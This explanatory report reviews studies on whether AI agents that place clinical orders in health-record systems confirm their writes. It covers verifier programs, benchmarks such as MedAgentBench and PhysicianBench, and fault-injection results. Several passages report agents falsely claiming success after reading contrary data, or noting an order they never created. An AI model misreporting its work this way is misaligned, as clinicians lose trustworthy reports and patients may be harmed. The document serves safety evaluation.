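A program that checked each write with a single read wrongly passed only 1 of 56 placement trials, but it also passed 9 of the 16 failed deletion trials.

The yardstick counted a task as successful if its full postcondition held at any reading before the deadline. So when the single read passed a failed deletion, it must have come after the deadline, tested less than the full postcondition, or fallen between two of the program's readings. The second explanation is plausible because a file's path can disappear before every site has discarded its data. Confirming that something is gone means checking every place where it might remain, so an agent that cancels order 9032 should not rely on the order's absence from a single list.

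The length of the deadline also matters. The researchers rescored the 56 ordinary placements with other deadlines. None had arrived within 10 seconds, 15 had within 20, 33 within 30 and 36 within 40. A 20-second deadline would have misclassified 18 slow but successful copies as failures. For drug orders, a deadline that short could lead to duplicates if the agent responded by resending the order.

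### Enforcing the program's verdict

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran new trials in which the agent's report of success went out only if the program had confirmed the result. The program ran outside the agent's session and had read-only access to the service's data. The agent could not change the postcondition.

After a failure, the program looked for the cause. If the agent had not sent a valid transfer, for instance because it gave a site's display name instead of the internal identifier the service needed, the program called the agent again with the correct target. If the transfer was valid but slow, the program waited and read again. It allowed up to three rounds within about two minutes, and kept the missed deadline on record even if the task later succeeded.

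The program accepted 109 of 112 placements and ended the other three as unverified. Half of the 112 were run with the delay. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.4%. The program also accepted all 50 deletions in the analysis, and later readings contradicted none of those either. Of the 56 placements run without the delay, 29 failed at first and succeeded only after another attempt or a longer wait.

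The later readings tested the same condition the program had tested, so they show that the accepted results lasted but could not detect errors that the condition doesn't cover. For example, a corrupted copy with the right number of bytes would have passed both checks.

In measurements on the two Claude models, enforcement raised model spending by 5% to 17%. For example, eight ordinary placements by Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.84 with enforcement and $1.57 without. These figures exclude the cost of running the service and the verifier.

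A hospital could copy the rule for accepting a report more safely than the rules for recovery. By the study's estimate, calling the agent again after every failure would have been unnecessary in 39 of the delayed trials, where waiting was enough. Copying a file twice does little harm, but an unnecessary second potassium order could harm a patient. For failures without the added delay, the program's diagnosis also matched the researchers' assessment in only 28 of 39 cases. For drug orders, the program should withhold the report and follow the rules for retries in the previous section, including using the original key.

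### Two ways to enforce the habit of reading

*Soteria* makes the read compulsory. Its rule for file writes is

∀*c*: write_file. ∃*c′*: read_file. *c* ≺ *c′* ∧ path match.

Every write must be followed by a read of the same path. A filter that judges one action at a time cannot enforce this, because the read has not happened yet when the filter judges the write. Soteria has the agent draw up a plan first and checks that every route to completion includes the read. When the task ends, it checks that the read took place.

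Four models attempted the 43 file tasks described earlier, where this was one of several rules:

| Model | Tasks with no broken rule: without Soteria | With Soteria | Tasks completed: without Soteria | With Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41.9% | 100% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.2% | 100% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 100% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% | 100% | 30.2% | 18.6% |

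Even with perfect compliance, more than four in five tasks still failed, and both Claude models completed fewer tasks than before. The paper reports higher success rates with Soteria for all four models because it counts a task as successful only if the agent also broke no rules. That measure is reasonable where breaking a rule is itself harmful, but the higher rates do not show that the reads caught errors.

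The formula has no term for the file's content, so an agent satisfies it by opening the file, whatever the file contains and however the agent interprets it. A GET that returned 40 mg would satisfy the same rule for drug orders. The rule would catch the one agent in the Onedata table that made no read, but not the six that ignored what they saw.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that keeps a ledger, a structured list of the facts the agent has observed, and adds it to the model's input at every step. Only successful reads can update the ledger, so after a write it shows the old state until the agent reads the new one, whatever the server replied. In the potassium case, order 9032 would enter the ledger only when a GET returned it, even if the server had already answered the write with a 201.

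The ledger thus keeps an unverified success out of the agent's list of facts. It does not make the agent do the follow-up read, and it does not compare the new entry with the request. If the agent skips the read, the ledger will still show no potassium order, and the agent might send another. The original reply remains in the conversation, which might prevent this.

The software also has a gate that checks some writes against the ledger before they go out. In tests on simulated customer service, three models did better on average with the ledger and gate, though all three completed fewer telecom tasks on a single attempt. One of the four domains was telehealth, which had only 20 tasks and no gate. With the ledger, single-attempt success there rose from 15.0% to 25.0% for Kimi K2.5, from 20.0% to 27.5% for GLM-5 and from 18.8% to 28.8% for MiniMax M2.5. These results cover the ledger as a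 whole, so they don't show how much the rule about write replies contributed. The most common remaining failure across the four domains, at 70.3%, was that the agent never took a required action.

### What a separate program costs

The Onedata results support having a program decide whether a write succeeded, because it applies the same test every time, whereas an agent might explain away a mismatch. But someone has to write the postconditions, arrange read access and maintain both.

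*Soteria's* developers spent a few hours writing each of three sets of 24 to 41 rules, starting from a language model's draft. When they audited the results, they still found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 rules for three domains and none for telehealth. A hospital has far more kinds of orders than these tests had tasks, and a clinician or pharmacist would have to approve each postcondition.

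A model may be able to fill in the values if people write the templates. In a pilot by Orzechowski and colleagues, one fixed prompt produced the correct postcondition for all 112 placement and deletion requests. But those requests followed set wording, which a doctor's instructions would not.

The program also needs timely access to the authoritative data, and identifiers that don't change. Where an EHR offers no API for a type of order, the program has to read the screens and is subject to their problems. It needs little computing power, since a program following 100 tasks at once used about a third of one processor core. The number of reads could be a bigger concern for a busy EHR. The program made about 32 reads per ordinary placement, although a hospital could read less often.

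Keeping the check up to date may take the most work. A correct order can start to fail if the hospital changes its drug codes, and a wrong one can start to pass if the hospital adds a field that changes an order's meaning. Shi and colleagues inspected every office-document run by hand because fixed scripts can mislabel unusual cases, and a postcondition for drug orders will also need manual spot checks.

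These drawbacks are easiest to justify for drug orders, which have well-defined fields and serious consequences. The agent can still make its own reads, since they help it find and repair mistakes. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied gained an average of 25.4 percentage points in accuracy between their first complete solution and their final one. But the agent should not be able to overrule the program. If a type of order has no postcondition yet, the agent can save a draft for a clinician to sign.

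## How well does the check work in tests on clinical agents?

To test a follow-up read, a benchmark needs a server that stores the agent's orders, and some of the server's replies must be missing or misleading. If the server always works and answers correctly, the check has no errors to catch. Few tests of clinical agents meet both requirements.

### A benchmark that stores nothing

MedAgentBench gives agents 300 tasks written by physicians, in ten categories such as recording a blood pressure or ordering potassium if the latest result is low. The agent can search the records of about 100 patients on a HAPI FHIR server, but its POST requests never reach that server. The program around the agent checks only that each request is valid JSON, the text format of FHIR data, and then replies that the request succeeded. The developers disclosed this. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu,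 Singh and colleagues, 2026), they kept the requests from the server because it takes about 90 seconds to start, which makes it slow to reset the records between tasks.

An agent does at least as well on MedAgentBench by trusting the reply to a write as by checking the record. If it ordered potassium and then looked for the order, it would find nothing. It should report the missing order, but the grader scores the requests in the transcript and gives no credit for that warning. Each extra read also uses one of the agent's eight rounds.

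In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues improved the agent but kept the same server arrangement. Their agent had a calculator and a ready-made tool for each kind of FHIR request, whereas the original agent had to write each HTTP request itself. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the new agent completed 91% of the tasks, compared with 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests. Success rose to 98% when the agent's instructions also included short lessons from its own failures. However, a model wrote these lessons after seeing the correct answers, and each category contains 30 versions of the same task, so a lesson from one version applies directly to the others. On 300 new tasks, the agent completed 266, or 88.67%.

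Both versions of the benchmark count correct answers and requests, so a score of 98% does not show that a server would have stored the orders.

Some of the errors that Chen and colleagues describe would also be hard for a follow-up read to catch. One task was to check a patient's potassium and, if it was low, order a replacement and "pair" it with a blood test the next morning. The agent sometimes ordered the morning test for patients whose potassium was normal. A verifier that took its postcondition from the agent's plan would confirm that order. Another task was to stop all drugs that can disturb a particular part of the heart's rhythm. The agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed another that named the drug only in free text instead of by code. A verifier that searched for remaining orders by drug code would miss it too.

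Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested the grading by inserting errors into correct MedAgentBench transcripts. In 38 of them, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory check that should come before an order, and the benchmark's grader passed all 38. Six language models then judged 416 edited transcripts, each with one error, as well as the correct originals. When the error didn't change the agent's final answer, the models flagged the edited version 46 percentage points more often than the original if they saw only the agent's requests, and 81 points more often if they also saw the server's replies. Seeing the replies also reduced false alarms on correct transcripts from 39% to 7%. MedAgentBench gives the same reply to any POST in valid JSON, so the improvement must have come from the replies to reads.

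### Benchmarks with a working server

Liu and colleagues give each PhysicianBench task its own HAPI FHIR server, which stores the agent's orders. The tool for placing an order returns a copy of the new entry. After the agent finishes, a program searches the server for orders written after the start of the task and compares them with the expected ones. The tasks come from real consultations between doctors and need an average of 27 tool calls, far more than most MedAgentBench tasks.

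GPT-5.5 did best of 12 models, completing 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded in all three of its runs on only 28% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% on a single attempt and 18% in all three. GPT-5.5 was still first on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard in June 2026.

About half of the failures were in clinical reasoning, and 19% were in placing orders. For both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common ordering failure was that the agent wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan for a patient with an adrenal disorder but did not create the referral. A doctor who read that note could reasonably assume that the referral had been made.

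A follow-up read can catch this kind of error, though the postcondition is harder to write than for the potassium order. In PhysicianBench, the agent often decides which orders the patient needs, so the clinician's instruction may not mention a referral. The verifier would have to extract the expected orders from the agent's note and look for each one in the record. That would catch the missing referral, but it would also confirm a referral the patient didn't need.

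PhysicianBench shows how often orders are missing when the server works normally. Liu and colleagues did not disrupt the server's replies or compare agents with and without a follow-up read, so their results don't show how many missing orders the check would recover.

*FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) also carries out the agent's writes, on a server that can be reset. Its 43 tasks involve booking appointments and arranging genetic tests, and fixed programs check both the agent's answer and the state of the server. The researchers compared five versions of an agent, which differed in whether they had a memory of earlier tasks and access to the FHIR specification. The best version with memory improved success by 9.1% over the baseline on tasks it had not seen. Like PhysicianBench, this test measures how well an agent does the task, and the grader does the follow-up read.

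| Benchmark | Does the server store writes? | What the grader checks | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedAgentBench | No | Answers and requests | 69.67% |
| MedAgentBench v2, original tasks | No | Answers and requests | 98% with memory |
| PhysicianBench | Yes | Stored orders, reasoning and notes | 46.3% |
| FHIR-AgentEval | Yes | Answers and the state of the server | 9.1% improvement over the baseline |

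The success rates are not comparable, since the tasks and models differ.

### One task, five different orders

Bellibatlu and colleagues returned to MedAgentBench in September 2026 to test whether an agent places the same order every time it gets the same task. They chose 50 tasks that can involve a write and ran each one five times with identical inputs on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and 0.05 allows almost none.

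The table counts task groups in which the agent placed at least one order. Each group consists of five identical runs and can appear in several rows.

| What differed between identical runs | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Any difference in the orders | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
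| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The 28 groups in the last row are the most worrying, because the agent recorded a different test, drug, dose or measured value for the same patient. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run put both numbers under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number). Another put 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third put 77 under the diastolic code.

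Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the difference in addresses matters by sending the same referral to two addresses on the server that comes with MedAgentBench. The server created the referral at /fhir/ServiceRequest and returned a 201, but rejected the request to /fhir/ with a 400. In the benchmark, the agent would have received a success message for both.

The agent therefore had no reason to correct the address. An accurate response from the server would have given it one, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks at least return the refusals a real server would send. Because a refused request changes no data, the benchmark would not need to be reset afterwards. The false message did not inflate the scores in this study, because none of the 251 passing runs had sent an order to an address that the server would refuse.

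The scores did not show how the agent failed. In 22 of Llama's 43 groups at the higher temperature, all five runs failed, although their orders differed. On the potassium tasks at that temperature, Llama placed orders in seven of the ten groups. The orders differed in all seven, and no run passed. Qwen never ordered potassium, and it passed 40% to 46% of the runs because those patients had normal levels and needed no order.

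A follow-up read would catch some of these differences more reliably than others. If the agent places no order or sends it to the wrong address, the read finds nothing, and the verdict is "not confirmed". In 33 of Llama's 43 groups at the higher temperature, at least one run would get this verdict, assuming the patient needed the order. If the agent writes 118 under the wrong code, the read detects the error only if the postcondition came from the clinician's instruction. A verifier that compared the record with the agent's own request could confirm three different blood pressures in three runs.

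Bellibatlu and colleagues do not expect their rates to apply elsewhere. They compressed both models to run on an ordinary graphics card. Also, the original MedAgentBench agent has to write its own HTTP requests, while the agent in the second version does not. When they reran Qwen with less compression, the wrong addresses disappeared, but the number of groups with a missing order rose from 4 to 12.

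### A test with faults in the tools

*MedToolFault and MedGuard*, from the University of Minnesota in November 2026, comes closest to directly testing the check. MedToolFault is a benchmark that uses MedAgentBench's tasks but carries out the writes and disrupts the tools. MedGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the tools and is designed to recover from the disruptions.

The benchmark has 255 test tasks, of which 60 require a write. For each task, the researchers chose the faults that could apply to it, which gave 806 combinations of task and fault. The faults fall into six classes:

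| Fault | What goes wrong | How MedGuard responds | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface drift | The server rejects a search term that the agent's instructions still use | Looks up the accepted term and corrects the request | 152 |
| Temporary error | A request fails with the code 503 | Repeats a failed read a limited number of times | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete data | A read returns an old result | Reads the authoritative source and fetches every page | 71 |
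| Patient mismatch | The results include another patient's data | Checks whose data it is and reads again | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | Keeps only final, amended or corrected results | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | The reply doesn't show whether the server stored the entry | Compares the record before and after | 120 |

The agent received the same unclear reply to every ambiguous write, but the server had already stored the entry in half of the cases and stored nothing in the other half.

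The main measure is safe success. For each run, it is

*Y* = *A* ∧ *S* ∧ ¬*U*,

where *A* means that the agent's answer is correct, *S* that the record contains every required change, and *U* that the record contains a forbidden change. The symbol ¬ means "not". Forbidden changes include duplicates, orders for the wrong patient, unnecessary orders and entries with the wrong content. An agent that never places the potassium order fails on *S*, but this alone does not count as an unsafe state, since nothing forbidden has happened to the record. Neither the agent nor MedGuard could see these conditions.

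### The rule for ambiguous writes

Before the agent creates an entry for a patient, MedGuard searches the record for equivalent entries and keeps their identifiers. If the reply to the write is ambiguous, it searches again and compares the two lists. There are three possible outcomes:

- **One new equivalent entry.** MedGuard treats the write as stored and does not repeat it.
- **No new equivalent entry.** MedGuard sends the write once more.
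- **Several new entries, or a failed search.** MedGuard leaves the outcome open.

The rule resembles the verify-before-retry method described earlier, but uses no idempotency keys and does not wait for a slow server. It relies on nobody else writing to the record and on new entries being visible immediately.

MedGuard, like the software that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested, checks a write only when the reply is ambiguous, so it would miss an order stored as 40 mg instead of 40 mEq. The results below therefore measure recovery from faults. They do not measure how well a follow-up read after every write would catch orders that the server has changed.

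### What MedGuard improved

The researchers tested eight models in nine configurations, with Qwen3-8B counted twice because it can run with or without "thinking", a stretch of reasoning before it acts. The first three columns of figures show the rate of safe success across all tasks:

| Model | No faults, no MedGuard | Faults, no MedGuard | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks (points) |
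| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
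| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |

The last column covers only the tasks that the model solved when there were no faults, and weights them equally, so it does not equal the difference between the previous two columns. On these tasks, agents without MedGuard failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the cases with a fault, and MedGuard helped all nine configurations. Across all tasks, the estimated gain for Qwen2.5-14B was small enough to be due to chance.

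The faults halved the success rate of Qwen3-8B with thinking, and MedGuard restored it to its fault-free level. Gemma recovered less than half of what it had lost. Llama gained 20 points on solvable tasks, but its overall success rate rose little because it had solved only 34 of the 255 tasks to begin with.

Most of the faults in this test affected reads, so the gains are not a measure of the write check alone. Ambiguous writes make up 120 of the 806 cases, or 15%. To separate the parts, the researchers removed them one at a time in further tests on four models, including the larger GPT-OSS-20B:

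| Part removed | Qwen3.5 | Ministral | GPT-OSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on reads | −6.5 points | −15.6 points | −9.8 points |
| Checks on writes | −4.8 points | −6.2 points | −7.4 points |

Removing the write checks lowered safe success by five to seven points, averaged over all the faults, for three of the four models. This is more than chance would explain. Few of the faults involved writes, so the loss in those cases could be large. For the fourth model, Llama, removing the write checks had no clear effect. Removing the general retries and corrections of search terms made no clear difference for any of the four.

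### Duplicates after a lost reply

The clearest result for the write check comes from the 60 cases in which the server had stored the entry but the reply did not show it. With an ordinary automatic retry, Qwen3-8B with thinking created duplicates in 51 of the 60. With neither a retry rule nor MedGuard, it created five. With MedGuard, neither it nor any of the other eight configurations created any duplicates.

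The business-system tests by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues could not separate the effect of the check from that of idempotency keys. MedGuard prevented the duplicates without keys, by comparing the record before and after a write. The test server made every stored entry visible immediately, which is the easiest setting for such a comparison.

Llama and Phi-4-mini created no duplicates in these cases even without MedGuard, but they also did poorly at placing the required orders. A hospital that tracked only duplicate potassium orders could therefore mistake an agent that rarely orders anything for a careful one.

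### Telling the agent to verify

MedGuard, not the model, decides whether to retry. The tests also included a simpler approach, telling agents to check their own work. One group of agents received a checklist covering the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each write, and had access to the same reads as MedGuard. Another group automatically received the raw results of those reads, including the record before and after a write, but had to interpret them without help.

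| Model | No help | Checklist | Raw evidence | MedGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

Under faults, only Ministral's rate of safe success improved noticeably with the checklist. Even when the relevant data was already available to them, the agents gained at most nine points, while MedGuard added 18 to 30. For Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

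These results agree with the Onedata tests, where most agents that falsely reported success had made a follow-up read first. In both studies, the agents had trouble drawing the right conclusion from the data. An agent that sees that order 9032 is new since the timeout still has to conclude that it should not resend the potassium order.

Extra tool calls alone do not explain the advantage. In a smaller test, the researchers limited every agent to 12 calls per task, including MedGuard's own reads, and MedGuard still raised the success rate by 16.1 points for Qwen3.5, 21.0 for Ministral and 14.5 for GPT-OSS. With MedGuard, Qwen3.5 made more calls on average (3.3 instead of 2.7) but processed about half as much text, probably because it spent fewer turns dealing with errors.

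MedGuard's advantage over a checklist was less clear on a separate set of 100 questions about other patients' records, where the agents only had to read. When the tools had faults, Qwen3.5 gave 89 correct answers out of 500 without help, 108 with the checklist and 130 with MedGuard. GPT-OSS gave 133, 175 and 187 correct answers, respectively. The differences between the checklist and MedGuard could be due to chance, and neither Ministral nor Llama clearly benefited from MedGuard.

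### More successes and more unsafe records

MedGuard left some models with more unsafe records. The researchers counted forbidden changes in the 202 cases per configuration that combined a fault with a task requiring a write:

| Model | Unsafe records without MedGuard | With MedGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 13 |
| Phi-4-mini | 22 | 71 |
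| Llama-3.1-8B | 125 | 174 |

The count also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with thinking, which had the largest gain in safe success.

One likely reason is that MedGuard helps requests get through whether or not they are correct. Without faults, Llama solved only 13.3% of the tasks, so many of its orders were probably wrong. Temporary errors would have stopped some of these orders, but MedGuard recovered from the errors and let the orders through. The same could happen in a hospital if an agent chose the wrong dose of potassium and the safeguard made sure the order arrived.

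The pattern appeared again when the researchers changed the tasks so that the correct decision depended on different values or on orders already in the record. With MedGuard, Ministral's safe success rose by 22.9 points, but its unsafe records in cases requiring a write also rose, from 172 to 307 out of 504. The overall improvement therefore did not come from carrying out required orders better, which the average alone does not show.

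GPT-OSS improved on both measures in another set of tasks, which applied fixed rules to records from a different source. Its successes under faults rose from 519 to 726 out of 732, and its unsafe records fell from 62 to 0 out of 435.

### When the safeguard hid the error message

On the same tasks, Qwen3.5 did much worse with MedGuard. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 under faults, and from 125 to 69 out of 138 without faults. Unsafe records fell from 12 to 0, so MedGuard would have looked like an improvement if only safety had been reported.

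The researchers found a likely cause in the transcripts. When Qwen3.5 sent a search with an invalid term, the server returned an error that explained the problem, but MedGuard replaced it with a general message that verification had failed. The agent then repeated invalid requests and never placed the order. All 290 cases in which Qwen3.5 succeeded alone but failed with MedGuard followed this pattern.

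The fix seems to be simple, since a verifier can withhold a report of success and still pass on the server's explanation, such as an OperationOutcome that names the missing field. The researchers did not test a corrected version, so it is unknown how many of the lost tasks it would recover.

The results also depended on where the fault was placed. MedGuard makes some reads before the agent's own request, and in the standard test these reads sometimes hit the temporary error first, so the agent's request met no fault. When the researchers placed the error on the operation the agent had asked for, GPT-OSS did 2.8 points worse with MedGuard than without it. Part of the apparent recovery from temporary errors was therefore due to the way the test introduced them.

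### Delays and other writers

The researchers also tested the two assumptions behind the write rule. To imitate a stale read, they let the server store the entry but hid it from MedGuard's next search. All four models failed in all 60 of these cases.

MedGuard creates a duplicate because its rule treats a search that finds no new entry as proof that the server stored nothing, so it sends the write again. The test hid the entry from only the next search, so a verifier that waited and searched again before resending would have found it. An idempotency key could also have prevented the duplicate. The test therefore shows a weakness in relying on a single search, but it does not show that a slower, more careful check would fail.

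In the other test, a second program added an equivalent entry while the agent was working. GPT-OSS succeeded in 3 of 120 cases without MedGuard and in 60 of 120 with it. The record was in an unsafe state in 58 of the 120 cases with MedGuard, but the other program's entry caused some of those states.

MedGuard does not use request numbers, so it cannot tell whose entry it has found. If both entries reached the record, it would find two new ones and report the outcome as undetermined, which is correct but does not remove the extra order.

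### Tests with leading models

All the models in the MedGuard tests are small. The largest, GPT-OSS, has about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and most of the others have fewer than half as many. The two models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested are also small. Small models matter in health care because hospitals can run them on their own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere, but they are far less capable than the best models available.

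The clinical tests with stronger models did not disrupt the tools. PhysicianBench tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a server that stored their orders and returned reliable replies. The closest test to combine stronger models with disrupted tools is the Onedata study, which is outside medicine. It included Claude Sonnet 5 and delayed some of the file transfers. Newer models have also begun to work through simulated EHR screens. HealthRex's *SimEHR*, a preview from the Stanford group behind PhysicianBench, includes a recording of Claude Opus 5.5 completing a demonstration task by clicking and typing. The developers want such tests to cover details that an API hides, such as whether the agent signed an order or left it as a draft. They plan to build a full benchmark, PhysicianBench-UI, in this environment.

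A stronger model would probably need less help than Qwen3.5 or Llama. After a timeout, it might search for the potassium order without being told to and interpret the result correctly. It would still need the search, though. If the search returned old data, a stronger model behind MedGuard would be no safer than a weaker one, because MedGuard decides whether to resend and the model can't stop it.

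## Which wrong entries pass the check?

Even with current data and a careful rule for retries, a verifier can confirm an order that harms the patient. An order goes through four stages:

what the patient needs → what the agent intends → what the agent sends → what the server stores

A basic follow-up read compares only the agent's request with the entry the server stored. If the agent makes a mistake before it writes the request, the server stores the mistake as sent and the two match, so the wrong entry passes the check.

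A postcondition written independently of the agent covers more of the chain. If it comes from the clinician's instruction, it can reveal any error between the instruction and the stored entry. It cannot reveal an error in the instruction itself, or in a decision that the clinician left to the agent. The table applies this to the potassium order:

| Error | Verdict if the postcondition copies the agent's request | Verdict if someone else wrote the postcondition |
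| --- | --- | --- |
| The order goes into another patient's record | Confirmed | Not confirmed, if the verifier identifies the patient itself |
| The agent calculates 80 mEq instead of 40 | Confirmed | Not confirmed, if the instruction gives the dose or a program calculates it |
| The order relies on an outdated or misleading result | Confirmed | Confirmed, unless the verifier also checks for a newer result |
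| The patient does not need the order | Confirmed | Not confirmed, if the instruction says when to order |
| The agent never places the order | None, because there is no request | Not confirmed, if the program expects an order |

### The wrong patient

Suppose the agent confuses two patients and sends the order for Patient/4417 instead of Patient/4471. The server returns a 201, and a read of the new entry shows 40 mEq of potassium chloride for Patient/4417. This matches the agent's request, so the entry passes the check. Patient/4471 gets no treatment, and Patient/4417 may get potassium despite already having a normal level.

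In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026 as *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity*, Klang, Glicksberg and colleagues tested whether agents notice mismatches in patient identity. They used emergency department data from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of real, de-identified patient records. Each agent received a batch of ten visit records for one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record. It had one tool to extract the codes and another to store them, and it could record "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure.

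One batch was clean. In each of three other batches, the researchers altered a single visit. They replaced the whole header with another patient's, changed one digit of the medical record number, or shifted the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total. The table shows how often three of them noticed the problem:

| Model | Another patient's header | One digit changed | Age changed |
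| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.4% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 failed to flag another patient's header in 82.6% of runs. GPT-5-chat gave no response in 12.6% of cases, which may have kept some codes out of the wrong record, but it never identified a mismatch. The other three models rarely abstained.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano detected the swapped header, the more obvious mismatch, more often than the subtle ones, but still at low rates. Klang and colleagues recommend explicit identity checks and abstention when the agent is unsure, but their abstract reports no test of either. They describe the central risk as "misbinding, not miscoding", meaning the agent copies the right code into the wrong patient's record. Such an entry would pass a follow-up read because the record contains the code the agent wrote.

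The altered ages and digits are weaker evidence than the swapped headers. A single wrong digit could be a typing error in the right patient's record, and the agents were asked to copy codes, not to check identities. The models named in the table are also more than a year old. Still, an ordinary program could compare the record numbers on ten visits and find the one that differs every time.

A verifier needs its own source for the patient's identity. If it takes the patient ID from the agent's search, it will repeat any mistake the agent made in identifying the patient. It could instead use the chart the clinician had open, or look up the patient by name and date of birth. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, calls for at least two patient identifiers in a safety goal cited by Ghafouri.

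Even when the agent picks the right patient, that patient may have two charts. If the agent writes to one and the nurses work from the other, the follow-up read confirms an order that the nurses don't see. The search for duplicate orders also misses any order in the other chart. BMJ Group (2026) reports on a US study that linked duplicate charts to a threefold higher risk of needing intensive care, although this doesn't show that the duplicates caused the harm.

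### The wrong dose

An instruction such as "replace potassium according to the protocol" leaves the dose to the agent, so the postcondition has no dose from the clinician to compare with the entry. The verifier then needs a second calculation of the dose, preferably from a program that applies the hospital's protocol to the patient's results.

Agents that handle many patients at once may need this most. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. When a single agent handled the whole batch, its accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating agent gave each task to a separate worker, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. These figures combine all three kinds of task, so the error rate for doses alone could be higher or lower.

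A second calculation won't catch an error if both calculations use the same wrong number. *Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty* classifies 61 information failures in the care of children with cancer. They include 11 typing errors, five measurement errors in height or weight, and one incorrect chemotherapy dose that resulted from an incorrect height. Two programs that calculated the dose from that height would produce the same incorrect dose.

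The clinician's instruction can also change before it reaches the agent. *One note in three* (2026) examines notes by three AI scribes, programs that listen to consultations and write them up. One scribe turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. If an agent takes spoken orders and the transcript contains an error like this, a postcondition based on the transcript would contain the same wrong drug as the entry, and the entry would pass. The verifier would need the recording or the clinician's confirmation to find the mistake.

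### An outdated or misleading result

Suppose a clinician sees yesterday's potassium result of 3.1 mmol/L and asks the agent to order 40 mEq, unaware that a test an hour ago showed 4.4. The agent sends the order correctly, and the postcondition matches the instruction, so the verdict is "confirmed".

The verifier could also require that the patient's latest final potassium result be below 3.5 and less than, say, six hours old. This would reveal the newer result. But it wouldn't help if the 3.1 came from an arm with a saline drip, because the drip can dilute the sample and make the potassium look low. The record would correctly show what the laboratory measured, and nothing in the potassium field would show that the measurement was misleading.

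People make similar mistakes about timing. *Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty* describes a case in which staff authorised an invasive procedure two days in advance and did not reconsider it when critical data were missing. Language models can also treat old information as current. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a model flagged a patient's past conditions as current reasons to avoid a treatment.

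Checks designed to stop an agent from acting on a misleading document may still fail. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), 17.4% of cases involving such a document ended in a high-severity error, despite fixed rules and a second model that checked the agent's actions.

### An order the patient does not need

Some instructions are conditional, such as "check the potassium and replace it if it's low". The postcondition then has to cover both possibilities:

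(*K* < 3.5 ⇒ *n* = 1) ∧ (*K* ≥ 3.5 ⇒ *n* = 0),

where *K* is the latest potassium result, *n* is the number of new potassium orders, and ⇒ means "implies". If the level is normal and the agent orders potassium anyway, the second clause is false. A similar clause would have revealed the needless morning blood tests in MedAgentBench v2.

Without such a condition, the verifier cannot distinguish a needed order from a needless one. The neurology review by Gorenshtein and colleagues suggests that models tend to do too much. In one study it covers, models recommended too many investigations in 17% to 25% of cases. In another, GPT-4 over-recommended a clot-dissolving drug in 11 of 105 stroke cases. Both studies measured recommendations, so the rates may differ for agents that place orders themselves.

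### An order the agent never attempts
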